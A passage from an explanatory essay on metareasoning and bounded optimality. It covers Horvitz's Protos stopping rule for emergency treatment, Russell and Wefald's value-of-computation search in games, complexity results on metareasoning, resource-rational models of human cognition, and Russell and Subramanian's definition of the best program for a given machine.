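If p is the probability of heart failure, giving fluids is worth 1.00 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p, and removing fluid is worth 0.40 × (1 − p) + 0.20 × p. The two are equal at p = 0.8, so Protos should give fluids unless heart failure is more than 80% likely. Delay reduces the value of the correct treatments. In the first case, the value falls ten times as fast for heart failure as for hypovolemia, so the threshold slowly rises.

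Protos calculated p from a network of 37 medical variables and the probabilities that connect them. An exact calculation required solving 108 smaller problems and took 865 seconds. Protos used a flexible method that solves the most informative of these first and, after each one, gives a lower and an upper limit for the final value of p. When Horvitz and colleagues measured the method on a similar problem, the gap between the limits halved about every 36 seconds. The gap shrank along roughly the same curve as the unfinished part of the answer in the worked example, but about fifty times more slowly.

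Protos treats every value between the limits as equally likely. Suppose the limits on p are 0.6 and 0.9. The midpoint is 0.75, so if Protos had to act now it would give fluids. Finishing the calculation can help only if p turns out to be above 0.8, which has a one in three chance. Removing fluid would then be better by 0.0375 on average, so even an instant exact answer is worth only a third of that, 0.0125. If each second of delay reduces the benefit of treatment by 0.001, computing for more than 12.5 seconds can't be worthwhile. With limits of 0.2 and 0.7, more computing would be worth nothing, because no result could change the treatment.

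Horvitz compared Protos with a program that always finishes the calculation and with an imaginary computer that finishes it instantly:

| Case | Protos stopped after | Value of Protos's choice | Value of finishing first | Value of an instant exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 seconds | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 2: new evidence, delay costlier for hypovolemia | 89 seconds | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
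| 3: as case 2, delay also costlier for heart failure | 113 seconds | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

In the first case, Protos stopped after solving one of 108 problems. Finishing the calculation would have led to the same treatment 14 minutes later, so the whole difference of 0.06 comes from the delay.

In the second case, Protos stopped after 11 problems, while the treatment was still in doubt, because more computing was no longer worth the wait. It chose fluids, the worse treatment by the exact probability, whereas the instant computer would have treated heart failure. Protos still did better than a program that took 865 seconds to determine the better treatment with certainty. It also did 0.01 better than a simpler rule that computes until the limits rule out one of the treatments.

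In the third case, Horvitz doubled the rate at which delay reduces the value of treating heart failure, and Protos computed for longer, contrary to the worked example. There, delay made every answer less valuable but never affected which answer was right. Here it also moves the threshold, and if p is close to the threshold, the limits can close in about as fast as the threshold moves, so the choice stays open. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) report several cases like this, and others in which Protos stopped sooner, as expected. For a patient with a similar choice of diagnoses, Protos computed for 115 seconds. When they lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made delay more dangerous, it stopped after 30.

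Geoffrey Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the estimates of how much delay harms a patient. To put a number on an outcome, he and Horvitz imagined a treatment that would either end the emergency at once or kill the patient painlessly. They then looked for the risk of death at which a patient would be indifferent between that gamble and ordinary treatment at a given time. The harm from waiting a minute is the increase in that risk when ordinary treatment comes a minute later. They measured it in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

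The tests show that the stopping rule works as intended, but they are weak evidence that it is useful in medicine. Horvitz said that he had exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay, because doctors usually have more time and his networks were too small to need such careful control. Horvitz and Rutledge added that other exact methods could solve these networks faster than theirs, so the 865-second calculation was a slow baseline. They expected larger gains from larger networks.

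Protos also usually looked only one step ahead. In the second case the EVC became positive again at 120 seconds, but Protos had already stopped at 89. Horvitz and Rutledge also found the opposite fault, in which each further step looked worthwhile while the patient's prospects kept getting worse. Looking further ahead takes more computing, and a program that decided how long to spend looking ahead would also have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Horvitz expected that designers would often have to end this regress at a level set by experience or assumption. He mostly studied how long to run a method, whereas Russell and Wefald turned to which of many computations to do next.

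### What Horvitz meant by bounded optimality

Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for making the best use of computation, given assumptions about the problems an agent will meet and the resources it has. For a single problem, the agent should choose, from the strategies it knows, the one with the highest net value when it runs for its best length of time:

S* = argmax over S of [max over r of V(S, r)],

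where S is a strategy, r the resources spent on it and V the net value. Stopping at once and acting counts as a strategy.

His example was a patient in intensive care who is struggling to breathe. If there is some time, a method that steadily tightens its limits on a probability does best. If the patient's oxygen falls critically low, a method based on random sampling wins because it gives a rough answer sooner. If the blood pressure collapses, the best choice may be a stored rule that needs almost no computing and never improves. Some invented numbers show the same pattern:

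| Cost per second | Thorough method, worth 1 − e^(−t) | Quick method, worth 0.8 × (1 − e^(−3t)) | Stored rule, worth 0.4 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | **0.57** | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 | **0.40** |

Horvitz also compared whole agents by their average performance over the mix of problems they would meet in some period. This is close to the definition that Russell and Subramanian gave in 1995. The main difference is that he compared agents and strategies that a designer already had, while they compared all the programs that a machine can run. He acknowledged this gap, writing that showing an agent is bounded-optimal requires a proof that no better method is possible, and that without one, researchers can only say which known method is best. He also doubted that "bounded-optimal" has a definite meaning in every situation, partly because the best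 choice might depend on how many levels of reasoning about reasoning the agent goes through.

### From machines to people

Psychologists turned Horvitz's theory of what a machine should do into a hypothesis about what people do. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015), published in *Science*, presented the approach as common ground for AI, cognitive science and neuroscience. It defined computational rationality as finding the decisions with the highest expected utility while taking into account the time and other resources that computation uses, in problems where most calculations can only be approximate.

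Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed the idea into a research method, resource-rational analysis, and set it out in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2020. The researcher describes the problem a mental ability solves and assumes a set of algorithms the mind might use, along with how much of its limited resources each would take. The researcher then finds the algorithm that best balances accuracy against resource use and compares its behavior with people's. If they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

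In Simon's guessing experiment, 70% of the symbols are X. Someone who recalls one past symbol at random and predicts that will be right 58% of the time, as Simon's subjects were. Recalling three symbols and going with the majority raises this only to 61%, and recalling five to 63%. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that, when each sample takes time, people often do best by deciding after very few. This doesn't fully explain the subjects' guesses, because always predicting X is right 70% of the time and requires no recall.

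A better test is an experiment in which researchers control the costs. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman published two such experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. They proposed that people adjust the starting number step by step and stop when more accuracy isn't worth the time. If each second closes the gap at the rate in the worked example, someone who starts 100 units from the truth should stop 5 units short when a second costs 0.05, and 10 units short when it costs 0.10. They varied the cost of time and the cost of errors separately. People adjusted less when time cost more and adjusted more when errors cost more, whether they had chosen the starting number or been given it.

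The main objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher who picks the costs after seeing the behavior can make almost any behavior look optimal, and researchers using the method are supposed to revise their assumptions when a model fails. Its defenders reply that the costs should rest on independent evidence, and that a model with fixed costs must then predict what people do in new conditions. The anchoring experiments meet this standard for the costs that the experimenters set, but researchers still have to guess the mental effort of each adjustment. Less ambitious theories also predict that people in a hurry are less careful. The results are therefore good evidence that people respond to costs in the right direction, but much weaker evidence that they stop at the best moment.

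More recent work also treats memory as a limited resource. Someone facing four equally common situations, each with a different best response, must keep track of two bits of information to respond correctly every time. With room for only one bit, they have to treat some situations alike. Samuel Gershman calls this policy compression. The Gershman Lab's *Working papers* include two studies from 2025 that extend the idea. One applies it to the brain activity and behavior involved in cognitive control. The other applies it to choices among many actions, where considering only some of them helps with the compression.

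The question of how long to compute also arises for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since every extra step takes time and money. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolò De Sabbata, Griffiths and colleagues trained models with a reward that measures how much the reasoning helps the model reach the right answer, minus a penalty for its length. Across three models, this cut the amount of text by 20–37% compared with standard methods, with about the same accuracy. The designers chose the size of the penalty, just as a physician estimated the penalty for delay in Protos.

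## Russell and Wefald on which computation to do next

Protos had one method and only had to decide when to stop it. A chess program can examine any of thousands of positions next, and most of them won't help it choose a move. The same problem arises in logic, where the rules allow many valid steps at each stage of an argument. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that choosing among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", a line the philosopher Thomas Icard quotes in *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014).

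Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a rule for choosing the next computation in the paper *Principles of Metareasoning* and the book *Do the Right Thing*, both from 1991. They treated a computation as an action whose expected utility depends on how long it takes and whether it changes what the agent does. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson proposed it in general terms and Good independently suggested using it to control a chess search. Russell and Wefald worked it out in detail and built programs that used it.

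### What one step is worth

At any moment the program has a current best action, α. Let S be a possible computation and α_S the action that will look best once S is finished. The net value of S is

V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|),

where E averages over the possible results, |S| is the time S takes, and TC is the cost of that time. The program judges both actions by what it will know after the computation. In notes on the book's third chapter, Liu (1999) lists the assumptions behind the formula. Delay must reduce the value of every action equally, and only the length of the delay may matter. Horvitz's emergency patients broke the first of these, because waiting did more harm under one diagnosis than under the other.

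Suppose a game program estimates move A at 0.5 and move B at 0.4, and one computation will show B to be worth either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability. If the answer is 0.2, the program plays A, as it would have done anyway. If the answer is 0.6, it switches to B and gains 0.1. The computation therefore has an expected gain of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, and the program should do it if using the time lowers the expected value of the game by less than that.

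The formula also ranks computations against one another. Here are three that the program might consider:

| Computation | Possible results | Gain | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check B | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Check A again | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Check move C, now at 0.1 | 0 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Checking C would improve the program's estimate of C but could not change its move. Checking A helps because the program would switch to B if A turned out to be worth only 0.3.

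Russell and Wefald's program does the computation with the highest net value, recalculates the net values, and repeats until none is positive. Here it checks A first. If A is worth 0.7, no result for B can matter, and the program plays A. If A is worth 0.3, B becomes the best move, but checking B is still worthwhile because the program would go back to A if B turned out to be worth 0.2. On average the program ends up with 0.555 after the deduction for computing, compared with 0.5 if it had moved at once.

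The program needs the probability of each possible result before it runs a computation. It can get these probabilities from records of how much similar computations have changed its estimates in the past. Furcy (1999), whose notes cover the first chapter, adds that metareasoning is worthwhile only if some computations are more useful than others and the program can learn which.

### When one step is not enough

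Comparing every possible sequence of computations would take far too long, so Russell and Wefald made two simplifications. Their programs compare only single computations, and they value each one as if it were the last before acting. Russell and Wefald called the second simplification the single-step assumption.

Valuing computations one at a time fails if the example changes slightly. Move A is still worth 0.5 and B's estimate is still 0.4, but B's value now depends on two independent unknowns, each equally likely to add or subtract 0.1. Each computation settles one unknown. After the first, B's estimate is 0.3 or 0.5, so it never beats A, and the computation seems to be worth nothing. After both, B is worth 0.6 a quarter of the time, so the two together gain ¼ × 0.1 = 0.025.

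If each step lowers utility by 0.005, a program that looks only one step ahead stops immediately. A better program settles the first unknown and continues only if the result is favorable. It takes 1.5 steps on average, which loses 0.0075 and leaves a net gain of 0.0175. Dividing the work into smaller steps makes the first program's mistake worse. If each step moved B by only 0.01, B would need eleven more good results than bad ones to overtake A, and the first program would never begin.

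This happens often in games. If the opponent has two replies to B that both seem to leave the program with a value of 0.4, B's value can rise only if both replies are weaker than they look, so examining only one of them cannot raise it. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald themselves called the single-step assumption "untenable in general".

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends computing, the best possible policy also computes, so the rule can stop too early but never too late. They also proved that if the rule would stop now and in every situation that further computing could lead to, then stopping is right. Both proofs assume that every computation carries the same penalty. Horvitz and Rutledge did see a program compute for too long, but in patients whose prospects worsened as it ran.

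### Othello

Russell and Wefald tested the approach on the board game Othello. Their program, MGSS*, repeatedly expanded the position with the highest estimated net value and moved when no position had a positive one. It played against alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks the same number of moves ahead along every line, skipping only lines that provably cannot affect the choice. Both programs scored positions with the same formula, so they differed only in which positions they examined. An earlier report (abstract on the Chessprogramming wiki) claimed only that the program "appears to rival" alpha-beta given the same time or the same number of positions. By 1989, Russell and Wefald reported that it beat alpha-beta soundly while expanding significantly fewer positions.

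Russell improved the program in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). MGSS* examined all the opponent's replies to a move at once, which wastes effort when the first reply is already strong enough to rule the move out. The new version, MGSS2, can examine replies one at a time, but it must then estimate a move's value from only some of the replies.

Suppose A is worth 0.5 and the opponent has three replies to B, each equally likely to leave the program with any value between 0 and 1. (Russell used a bell curve, but an even spread keeps the sums short.) The program has examined one reply, which leaves 0.6. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so B is worth at most 0.6, and the two unseen replies bring its expected value down to

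∫ (1 − x)² dx from 0 to 0.6 ≈ 0.31.

If the program examines one more reply, B's estimate rises to at most 0.42, even if that reply also leaves 0.6 or more, because one reply is still unexamined. That isn't enough to beat A, so examining one reply has no value by itself. If the program examines both remaining replies, B beats A a quarter of the time, and the average gain is about 0.02. MGSS2 handles this case because it also considers examining several replies to the same move together, and it chooses the option with the highest gain per reply. This fixes the problem with the single-step assumption for one position at a time, but not for unknowns in different parts of the tree.

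Russell set MGSS2's cost of time so that it would play at least as well as alpha-beta, and then counted the positions each program examined:

| Alpha-beta looks ahead | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At a depth of six moves, MGSS2 examined about one position for every sixty that alpha-beta examined. Its wins are weak evidence that it also played better, because an evenly matched player wins at least six games out of eight about one time in seven. The count of positions exaggerates the saving, since MGSS2 does more work on each one. It would have taken less time than alpha-beta only if it spent less than about sixty times as long on each position.

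Russell expected the advantage to be larger in games with more moves to choose from, such as Go. The approach did not displace brute-force search in chess. Radovilsky and Shimony (2004), in *Generalized model for rational game tree search*, still described brute-force search as the best contender there. They used the value of information to decide where a program should search exhaustively and where it should plan.

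Without an opponent, the same rule leads to a different search. Prasangsit (1999) describes the book's route-finding program, DTA*, which uses distance estimates that can only rise as it looks farther ahead. Suppose it estimates one road at 10 miles and another at 12. Looking farther along the 12-mile road is pointless, because a higher estimate would not change the choice. Looking along the 10-mile road can change the choice, but only if every way of continuing along it is longer than 12 miles. DTA* therefore begins with the continuation least likely to exceed 12 miles, since one short continuation is enough to show that more searching won't help. Russell and Wefald tried the program on sliding-tile puzzles, robot path planning and computer vision problems.

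### Simulated games and real gambles

By 2012, strong Go programs evaluated a move by simulating thousands of partly random games from it. Many used a method called UCT to choose which move to simulate next. UCT comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to earn as much as possible from several slot machines with unknown payouts while learning which is best.

Nicholas Hay, Russell, David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony objected that the gambler loses money on every bad machine, whereas a simulated loss does the program no more harm than a simulated win. UCT therefore too rarely simulates moves that currently look poor. It also has no rule for when a Go program should stop simulating and move, because a bandit problem goes on forever.

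They recast the problem as a sequential decision process. The state consists of the results so far. In each state the program can pay a cost c for another computation, or stop and take the action that looks best. A policy, which fixes what to do in every state, is worth

E[value of the best-looking action on stopping] − c × E[number of computations].

In small cases, working backwards gives the best policy. In the example with two unknowns, each computation subtracts 0.005. After a good first result, the program can stop with 0.5 or compute again and expect ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.545. After a bad one, it should stop with 0.5. Computing at the start is therefore worth ½ × 0.545 + ½ × 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.5175, more than the 0.5 from stopping immediately.

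Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the example this limit is 0.025/0.005 = 5, and the best policy averages 1.5. The limit applies only to the average, and a single run can include any number of computations. Suppose move A wins half the time, while move B wins either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal chances. If c is suitably small, the best policy is to keep simulating B until its wins and losses differ by two. Whenever they are level, the program has the same information as it did at the start, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is too, however many simulations it has already run. The paper gives the chance that they are level again after two more simulations as one in three, but the win and the loss can come in either order, so the chance is 2 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9. About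 one run in 3,300 is still undecided after 20 simulations.

Russell and Wefald next show that a program can't choose its next computation by scoring each one separately and taking the highest score, as a gambler can with machines in the standard bandit problem. The best computation to do first can depend on the value of a move that neither computation concerns. In their example, move 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and move 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The program can find out either value, but each check subtracts 0.2 from its result. Move 3 has a known value. If that value is 0, checking move 1 first is better, with an expected result of 1.05 against 1.01. If it is 1, checking move 2 first is better, with 1.20 against 1.14.

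For practical use they proposed a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of computations as long as they all concern the same action. It solves the example with two unknowns, since both concern B. It can still miss computations that are useful only in combination. If A could turn out to be worth 0.42 or 0.58, and B 0.35 or 0.45, checking only one can't change the move, but checking both changes it a quarter of the time. In tests with 25 possible actions, the blinkered policy did significantly better than the one-step rule and the other methods they compared it with.

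They then adapted Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose the first move of each simulation using an upper bound on the value of information. Deeper in the tree, the program still used UCT. It stopped simulating when another simulation was worth too little and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of 1,000 games against the UCT version. Its advantage was largest at intermediate numbers of simulations, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were too few, and the saved simulations added little when there were very many. They left out Pachi's stronger engines because the extra features in those engines would have obscured the comparison.

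### Choosing computations takes computation

A program that follows Russell and Wefald's rule has to estimate the value of each possible computation, but the formula leaves out the time these estimates take. Including that time would require another calculation, which also takes time, and this leads to the same regress that Horvitz ran into.

The regress matters because the best computation is not always easy to identify. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) for three problems that most metareasoning programs face in some form.

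The first is dividing time among several anytime algorithms. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper has from midnight to 5 a.m. to plan delivery routes in three cities, and an algorithm for each city improves on the default routes the longer it runs. The newspaper knows exactly how much each algorithm will save for any running time. The most it can save in five hours is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4.

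They proved this problem NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from algorithms that need a long setup before they improve anything. Such an algorithm takes up a fixed amount of time and helps only if it fits, like a heavy item in a bag with a weight limit. Dividing the time is easy if every algorithm gives steadily diminishing returns, as the flexible algorithm in Horvitz's stopping problem does. It is also manageable when time comes in a modest number of whole steps, because a program can build up the best plan for one city, then two, then three.

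The second problem is deciding which of several actions to evaluate. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig, which is worth 1:

| Site | Worth if the metal is there | Chance that it is there | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Silver | 3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Copper | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

The test for gold is right 14 times in 15, and the others are always right. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, because testing for copper could no longer change its decision. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without testing. Finding just the best first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the newspaper problem, even when each action needs only one test and can be worth only −1, 0 or 1.

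In the third problem, the robot has to identify its situation. It stands at a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping a hole is worth 1, but a mistake destroys the robot, so it walks away for 0 unless it is certain. It can check whether it is indoors, drop something and listen, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, since that is the only test that can sometimes identify the gap by itself. If it has time for two, it should drop something first, which gives an expected utility of 5/12. Starting with either of the other tests gives at most 1/3. A robot that looked only one step ahead would therefore start with the wrong test when it had time for two. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is PSPACE-hard in general, which puts it among problems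 that researchers believe to be harder still.

These are worst cases. Conitzer and Sandholm concluded that the policies decision theory recommends are sometimes infeasible, but did not offer this as an argument against metareasoning. Other cases are easy. Hay and colleagues studied a program that compares an action of known value with an uncertain one, and at first considers every success rate for the uncertain action equally likely. They showed that if each simulation costs c, the program never needs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c is 0.001. Computing the best policy takes time proportional to 1/c².

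### Settling the choice in advance

One reply to the regress is to approximate. A program only has to choose computations well enough that the benefit of better choices outweighs the time spent choosing. MGSS2's formula contains an integral that would be slow to work out during a game, so Russell simplified it and looked up the standard curves in tables he had computed beforehand.

In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) studied how to divide resources between planning a solution and carrying it out. In an invented example, a program has four seconds and two methods, and doesn't know which one suits the problem. The suitable method gives an answer worth 1 − e^(−t) after t seconds, while the other takes four times as long to reach the same quality. If the program picks at random, the expected value of its answer is 0.81. If a one-second test will identify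 the suitable method, three seconds remain and the expected value rises to 0.95. The test is worth doing if it takes less than about 2.4 seconds. With a one-second deadline, that limit falls to about 0.44 seconds. A designer can make this calculation once and store the result as a rule, so the program doesn't have to repeat it each time.

The other reply is to do the computation in advance and store the result, which the agent can then use many times. In his notes on the second chapter of *Do the Right Thing*, Furcy calls this compilation, which means turning slow, explicit reasoning into quick rules that give the same or nearly the same decisions. Russell and Wefald wanted agents to compile their reasoning about computations as well as their reasoning about the world. A rough rule can supply a default at once, and a more precise one can override it if there is time. Software that automatically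 chooses and tunes machine-learning methods already works partly this way. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, cite auto-sklearn, which first tries methods that did well on earlier datasets. They doubt, though, that existing tools of this kind make provably optimal use of their time.

Compilation ends the regress for the agent by passing it to the designer, who must decide how much to compile and how carefully. But the designer can test finished programs against each other, as was done with MGSS2 and alpha-beta. Such a contest takes into account all the computation each program does, including the computation it uses to choose what to compute. It does not show whether an unwritten program would do better still, a question Russell and Subramanian later asked.

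A program can also learn its rules for choosing computations. Choosing them perfectly is intractable, so the method in *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) trains a policy by trial and error. The method relies on the true value of a computation lying between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. In the example with two unknowns, these are 0 and 0.025, so a policy that gives some weight to the value of perfect information will not stop at once. Callaway and colleagues found that the learned policy matched the blinkered policy in choosing among separate actions. In planning several moves ahead, it beat both the one-step rule and an extended version of the blinkered policy.

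Language models that reason in writing before they answer can also learn when to stop during training. De Sabbata, Griffiths and colleagues trained theirs with a penalty for length, so the finished model needs no separate calculation to make that decision. Their reward applies to the reasoning as a whole, whereas a rule that valued each word separately would repeat the single-step mistake. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers now and an 80% chance after 500 more words, a right answer is worth 1, and each word carries a penalty of 0.0001. The 500 words add 0.20 to the expected reward and incur a penalty of 0.05, so they are well worth writing. The next word on its own almost never changes the answer, so a model that looked only one word ahead would stop immediately.

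## Russell and Subramanian on the best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian gave a precise form to the question of whether an unwritten program would do better. They defined what makes a program the best one a machine can run, worked out how to find that program for a very simple kind of machine, and then loosened the definition to get more general results.

### From actions to programs

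The definitions start from outward behavior. An *agent function* f fixes what the agent does at each instant, given everything it has observed up to then. Doing nothing counts as an action, so f also determines how long the agent takes to react. An environment E changes in response to the agent's actions and supplies its next observation. A utility function U gives a score to the whole history that results. The value of f in E is therefore

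V(f, E) = U(the history that f produces in E).

A designer who is unsure which environment the agent will meet gives each environment E a probability p(E) and uses the weighted average, Σ p(E) × V(f, E). An agent is perfectly rational if its function has the highest average of all possible functions.

Russell and Subramanian add a computer to that definition. They call it the *architecture* M, a fixed device that runs a program one step at a time. At each step, M takes the program, the contents of its memory and the latest observation, and returns new memory contents and an action. Running program l on M therefore produces an agent function. An agent function is *feasible* on M if some program can produce it there. Feasibility is stricter than computability because M has to produce each action at the right time step, not just eventually.

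The bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M),

where L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and V(l, M) is the average value of the function that l produces on M.

Suppose a machine must answer questions that each have two possible answers. A right answer is worth 10, minus 2 for each second of delay, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The machine takes three seconds to work out an answer, and it can run only two programs, one that guesses immediately and one that computes the answer first. The function that gives the right answer immediately is worth 10, but neither program implements it. Guessing is worth 5 on average and computing is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so guessing is the bounded-optimal program for this machine. On a machine three times as fast, computing is worth 8 and becomes the best program.

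A real machine has far more possible programs. Russell and Subramanian's example is a computer with eight megabytes of memory, which could hold any of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but because the number is finite, at least one must score best against a given group of grandmasters.

Limiting the programs can also change what counts as good behavior. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players with unlimited computing power play a fixed number of rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the one before it, and so on back to the first. This reasoning can fail when the players are machines with a limited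 number of internal states. A two-state machine can cooperate until its opponent defects, but it can't count to 100, so it can't plan to defect only in round 100. In 1994, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved Abraham Neyman's theorem that such players can settle into near-complete cooperation as long as their number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a result about bounded optimality in which the scarce resource is memory.

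### Who has to justify the thinking

An agent that tries to choose its computations rationally runs into the regress that troubled Horvitz, and Russell and Wefald. Choosing among programs avoids this regress. Suppose a third program spends half a second considering whether to compute, and then computes. It earns 10 − 7 = 3, so it scores lower than the other two. The score already accounts for that half second, so no further reasoning is needed to decide whether it was worthwhile.

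This also explains how rules of thumb can be justified. A rule that limits how far ahead a chess program looks will sometimes stop the search just before it finds a better move. Nobody could justify stopping there by considering only that position, but the rule is justified if a program scores higher with it over all the positions it meets.

The philosopher Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, discusses the regress alongside a second puzzle, which is that it sometimes seems rational for a limited agent to act irrationally. The guessing program does this whenever it guesses wrong, because the question itself determines the right answer. One strategy he reviews is to judge behavior by the deliberation that produced it. Bounded optimality is similar, but it judges the program by its average performance.

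The definition does not count the time the designer spends finding the program, so a search of a thousand years would not lower V. Russell and Subramanian therefore wanted to show that the search is short for some machines.

### Three rules and an uncertain deadline

Their simple machine runs a fixed list of decision rules. Each rule takes a known number of seconds and recommends an action of known average quality. When the deadline arrives, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. After each decision, the machine clears its memory and the environment resets.

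Suppose an agent has three rules with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. With six seconds, that is rule 2. If each second lowers the value of the result by c, the best program runs the single rule with the highest quality minus c times its running time. At c = 0.05, that is rule 3, with 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. In both cases the agent will use only one result, so running any other rule wastes time.

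An uncertain deadline is more interesting. Suppose it is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a signal tells the machine when it arrives. If the machine runs all three rules in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds. It has a 50% chance of being interrupted between 2 and 7 seconds, when rule 1 is the best it has finished, and a 30% chance of being interrupted after 7 seconds, when rule 2 is. It can't finish rule 3. The program's value is

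0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Rule 2 alone finishes after 5 seconds and is worth 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. Running rule 1 first gives the machine something to act on between 2 and 5 seconds, but it delays rule 2 by two seconds, and the gain and the loss are both 0.06. If the quality of rule 1 rises to 0.3, the gain is 0.09 and the loss only 0.04, so the sequence beats every single rule:

| Program | Value if rule 1 has quality 0.2 | Value if rule 1 has quality 0.3 |
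|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 alone | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Rule 2 alone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rule 3 alone | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Rules 1, 2 and 3 in order | 0.25 | **0.30** |

With three rules, a designer can check every sequence by hand. For longer lists, Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best program that runs its rules in order of increasing quality and running time, so the designer only has to decide which rules to include. With 40 rules, that leaves 2⁴⁰ choices, about a trillion. Their method avoids checking them all by filling in a table of the best value of any sequence that ends with a given rule at a given time. The number of steps grows with the total running time of the rules multiplied by the square of the number of rules. If the 40 rules take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, the method takes about 1.3 million steps.

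The search can be hard even for this toy machine. John Binder showed in 1994 that if the designer can learn about the deadline only by looking up its probability at individual times, any method needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, in which a neural network reads each letter's zip code and the machine sends the letter to a bin. The deadline is the arrival of the next letter. If no network has finished by then, the current letter goes in a reject bin. They assumed that a network that runs for t seconds reads the code correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second, 93% after three and 99% after five. The designer could choose from 40 networks with running times of 1 to 40 seconds.

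At the best setting, six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network. The real sorter that inspired the example used a single network. The improvement needs no extra computing power. When letters come more slowly, the sequence's advantage comes from rejecting fewer of them, because a quick first network gives the machine an answer even when the next letter comes early. When Russell and Subramanian made the gaps between letters more irregular but kept the average at 20 seconds, the sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

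The 7% depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian chose for convenience. The program is the best only among those that run a fixed list of networks, each starting from scratch. A program that let one network build on another's work, or that stopped early when an address was clearly printed, might do better, but the machine can't run it.

### A machine k times faster

Proving that a program is the best possible is usually too hard, and the best program may be different on another computer. Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary algorithms, and they avoid it by ignoring constant factors. Sorting a million items takes about 20 million steps with a good method and a trillion with a poor one, so the poor method needs a machine 50,000 times as fast to finish in the same time. With a billion items, it needs one about 33 million times as fast. A method that takes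 twice as long as the best one needs a machine only twice as fast, however many items there are.

Russell and Subramanian define *asymptotic bounded optimality* along these lines. Let V*(l, M, n) be the value of program l on machine M in the worst environment of complexity n. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are a number k and a size n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n above n₀,

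V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n),

where kM is the same machine running k times as fast. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide for themselves how long to run.

If only correct answers count and their value falls with time, this standard is the same as the usual one for an efficient algorithm. It also has the same weakness, because the definition sets no limit on k. For a game of fixed size, such as chess, a hopelessly slow program could meet the standard if k were large enough. Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied unless k were enormous.

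### One program for any deadline

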